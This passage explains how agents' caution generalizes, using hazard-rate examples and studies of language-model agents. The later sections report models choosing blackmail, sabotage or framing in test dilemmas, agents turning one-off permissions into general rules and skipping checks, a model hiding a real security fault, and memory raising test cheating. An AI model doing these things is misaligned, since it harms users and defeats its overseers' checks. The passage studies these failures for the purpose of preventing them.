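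If all values lie between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is 4(*L* + Λ)*W*. The gap can't exceed 4, so the limit adds no information once (*L* + Λ)*W* reaches 1. When *L* + Λ is 10, this happens at a distance of only 0.1. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest making the network less sensitive to its inputs, which lowers Λ. This could make a cautious agent less safe, because it may need to react sharply to a small sign, such as a faint smell of gas.

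The theorem covers new inputs but not new tasks, since it assumes the mix of tasks stays the same. It also concerns predictions, and a small prediction error can change which action the network takes. In the lever task with 55 percent traps, trying the new lever is worth 9 points and pulling the known lever is worth 10. A network that overestimates the new lever's value by slightly more than 1 point will pull it, and will hit a trap in 55 percent of tasks instead of none.

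### Preparing for a wider mix of tasks

For agents, the evidence on new tasks is less encouraging. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta et al., 2022) describes a robot that has to find a goal. After meta-training, it explores efficiently and walks to any goal location in the training distribution. When the goals come from a slightly larger area, its exploration "fails catastrophically" and it doesn't adapt. The robot had learned to search where the training goals appeared, which is the best strategy if goals never appear anywhere else.

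An obvious remedy is to train for the worst mix of tasks within some distance of the training mix, called an *uncertainty set*. A policy trained against a large set can cope with bigger changes but may adapt slowly, while one trained against a small set adapts quickly but is brittle. Ajay and colleagues therefore train several policies:

1. The program trains one policy on the original tasks and learns a model of how those tasks vary.
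2. It uses this model to imagine tasks outside the original mix.
3. It trains further policies, each against the worst mix in a wider uncertainty set.
4. In deployment, the agent uses Thompson sampling to find out which policy suits the new tasks, and that policy then adapts to each task.

This improved results on simulated robots under a wide range of changes. The sets can include tasks that training left out, which CVaR can't do because it only changes the weights of existing tasks. For example, if the distance is the KL divergence from the training mix to the new one, a limit of 0.1 allows up to 9.5 percent of the new mix to be entirely new tasks. But the program has to construct those tasks from the training tasks. It can place a goal further away, but it probably won't generate a gas leak if no training kitchen had gas.

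Mistakes in the fourth step are also permanent. The agent learns which policy suits the new tasks by trying out policies, and one trained on too narrow a mix of tasks may lead it into a trap on the first try. A cautious designer could start with the policy trained on the widest set of tasks and allow the others only as evidence comes in, though even the widest set may be too narrow.

Some agents described in earlier sections stayed careful when conditions changed, including those that avoided marbles of unseen colours and those that coped with obstacles moved towards the edge of a grid. In both cases, the researchers chose a single kind of change to test.

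### Why safe experience should make an agent bolder

Now suppose that nothing about the situation is new. A kitchen has many unfamiliar switches, and every flip does damage with the same unknown probability, the kitchen's *hazard rate*. In training, the program draws this rate for each kitchen, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is the coin example again, with damage in place of heads, so after *n* safe flips and no accidents the estimated risk of the next flip is

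$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

The agent's estimate of the risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 1 percent after 98 safe flips. A well-trained agent should therefore become less cautious, since otherwise it would be ignoring evidence that its training taught it to use.

If a safe flip earns 1 point and damage loses 20, flipping becomes worthwhile once the estimated risk falls below 1 in 21, which takes 20 safe flips. Raising the loss to 200 only delays this until there have been 200 safe flips. An agent that refuses to flip switches can't collect this evidence itself, but it may get it by watching a mentor, or from switches with so little at stake that flipping them was worthwhile anyway.

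After 98 safe flips, the estimated risk of the next flip is 1 percent, but the chance that the next 100 will all be safe is only 99/199. An agent that now flips every switch it meets therefore has about an even chance of causing an accident within those 100 flips.

How quickly the agent grows bolder depends on the hazard rates in its training kitchens. If half of them have a rate of 0 and half a rate of 20 percent, 20 safe flips reduce its estimate of the hazard rate to 0.23 percent, because a dangerous kitchen is then very unlikely. Similarly, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that for predictors trained on a mix of task types, the probability of the wrong types shrinks exponentially if each new example favours the true type on average.

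A designer can slow the agent down by leaving very safe kitchens out of training. If the lowest damage rate in training is 5 percent, the agent's estimate can never fall below that, and an agent that loses 20 points for damage will never find the next flip worthwhile. It will stay this cautious even in a kitchen where every switch is harmless.

However, a long safe run may itself be a new situation. With rates spread evenly from 5 to 100 percent, 200 safe flips in a row would occur in about one in 6 million training kitchens, even if the agent flipped 200 switches in every one. A real network would be trained on almost no such runs, so training would hardly determine what it does after one.

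### One hazard rate for everything, or one for each action

The agent in the example learns about every switch from each safe flip because the training program draws one hazard rate per kitchen. If the program draws a separate rate for each switch, the agent learns nothing about the other switches from safe flips of one. It can become confident about a switch it has used 98 times, but it still estimates a 50 percent risk for the first flip of any other switch.

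| Safe flips so far | One rate, 0 to 100% | One rate, either 0 or 20% | One rate, 5 to 100% | Separate rates, next switch untried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.9% | 19% | 50% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 0.23% | 9.3% | 50% |
| 98 | 1% | practically 0 | 6% | 50% |

A designer who wants the agent to stay careful with each new kind of action should draw the hazard for each kind separately. The agent still learns which actions are safe, one at a time. A dogmatic prior is stricter, because nothing the agent sees while following the trusted policy changes the probability it assigns to the punishing world.

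Training with separate hazards is easy to undermine by accident. Suppose all the switches share one hazard rate in one training kitchen in a million, and each switch has its own rate in the rest, with every rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that 25 different switches all turn out safe is about 1 in 34 million if the rates are separate and 1 in 26 if the rate is shared. After 25 safe switches, an ideal agent therefore thinks the rate is more likely than not to be shared, and its caution then declines quickly.

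Lower hazards would prevent this. If new switches do damage only 1 percent of the time on average, a run of 98 safe ones is unsurprising and favours separate rates over a shared one by about 37 to 1, so the agent's estimate stays at 1 percent. But the agent will leave the switches alone only if the penalty for damage is more than 99 times the reward for a safe flip, and networks may learn poorly from rare, very large losses.

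In a real kitchen, only some actions share a hazard. If ten light switches work safely, the wiring is probably good, but that is very little evidence about the gas valve. The training tasks could copy this by giving each group of similar actions its own hazard rate. Actions with little at stake should not share a rate with actions that can't be undone, because the agent could then treat a long series of safe chores as evidence that an irreversible action is safe.

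### Language models in situations their safety training left out

Training a large language model is only analogous to meta-training. Developers don't draw tasks from a distribution with a known hazard rate, so nobody can calculate what a Bayes-optimal model would do. But developers do choose cases for safety training and hope the resulting behaviour carries over to other cases.

Anthropic has tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different kinds of material. Size is in tokens:

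| Extra training material | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases like the test greatly improved the test score once the answers included good reasoning, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on advice conversations gave better audit results, although those conversations looked much less like the test. The user faced the dilemma in these conversations, and the model only had to explain what would be right.

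Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text when safety training doesn't cover a situation. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When tested with tools, the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and AIs behave badly in many stories. It misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If it's right, changing the text a model learns from should also help. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

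A kind of variety that took less effort to add also helped. The team added descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. Behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster during reinforcement learning.

These tests measure whether a model does something plainly wrong, not whether it is careful when it doesn't know what is safe. Still, the results suggest that a designer shouldn't train an agent only on the dangers that appear in its safety test. Such training would teach the agent something too narrow and make the test much less useful for finding out whether the agent is safe.

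In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training has generalized better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But all ten problems already had good public tests, which unforeseen dangers rarely have.

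### Language models after harmless chores

Many language-model agents now keep notes between sessions, so what happens in one job can affect how careful they are in the next. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. The researchers then gave it simulated tasks with much more at stake, such as a large payment to an unverified account, where it should have asked the user or run a check first.

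Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1 percent of cases. With notes, the rate was 66 to 81 percent for Sonnet and 35 to 58 percent for Opus, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

This test combines safe experience with an instruction from the user. But the agents skipped checks they could have run without bothering anyone, so they weren't only respecting the user's wish to be left alone. In another version, the user asked only for speed on one chore and said nothing about confirmation. Sonnet's notes from these chores still raised its rate to between 51 and 57 percent on the tasks where it should have asked the user.

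Much of the problem arose when the agents wrote their notes. Of 599 notes, 93 percent recorded broader permission than the user had given. For example, "No need to check with me" during a clean-up became a general rule against asking for confirmation. When the agents read the original conversation instead of a note, the rates were usually lower, at 10 to 60 percent. An ideal Bayesian agent would keep track of where each piece of evidence came from. A note that leaves this out turns permission for one kind of action into permission for all of them, much as a shared hazard rate treats evidence about one kind of action as evidence about all of them.

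Liang and colleagues also tested how agents behave after a procedure has worked repeatedly. In up to ten sessions, the agents correctly updated outdated software tests to match working code. They were then given correct tests that had caught a real fault, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. After ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82 percent of cases when it had its notes, compared with 3 percent without any memory and 1 percent with the original record, which showed the circumstances of its past successes.

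More capable models weren't consistently safer. On a benchmark of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from the test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18 to 19 percent. The paper suggests training agents to record and respect the limits of each memory, but doesn't test this.

Ordinary experience can also make agents safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models up to 20 routine tasks, such as reading emails or checking account balances, followed by a harmful request. All seven behaved more safely after the routine tasks. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights behaved safely in 6 percent of cases when the harmful request came first and in 58 percent after 20 tasks. The largest Gemma model improved from 83 to 92 percent.

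Sun and colleagues then replaced parts of the earlier conversation. The models still became safer when random text replaced their own answers, so the users' requests seem to have mattered most. The suggested explanation is that a series of ordinary tasks brings out the behaviour the model learned for its role as an agent. These models did not become more willing to do harm after 20 tasks that had gone well.

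The two studies tested different kinds of caution. A model can often recognise a harmful request from its wording, without estimating a hazard rate. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the request looked legitimate, and the agent had to look for a reason to stop. Those experiments are closer to the case of the unfamiliar switch, and in them the agents' notes from harmless chores made them far less careful.

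### Checking each action before it happens

There is little direct evidence on training language models to stop or ask before irreversible actions. The training experiment in *HiL-Bench* taught a model to ask for missing information, but none of its tasks involved danger. Another approach is to require a check before the agent changes anything.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) describes such a check, called BlackSwan. Before each action that would change something, the agent predicts the intended effect and lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It tests these suspicions against what it has already seen or with further actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. It carries out the original action only if the tests rule out every suspicion. Earlier methods mostly look for evidence that an action is right,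 but Oh and Ok point out that a wrong action often passes all of those tests.

On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, the method's success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's when the model reasoned at length first, and 25.2 points higher when it didn't. These figures measure completed tasks, not how many accidents the check prevented. The check is a fixed step before every change, so it still happens after a safe run. But the model still has to identify the ways an action could go wrong, and it may identify fewer if its notes record no past problems.
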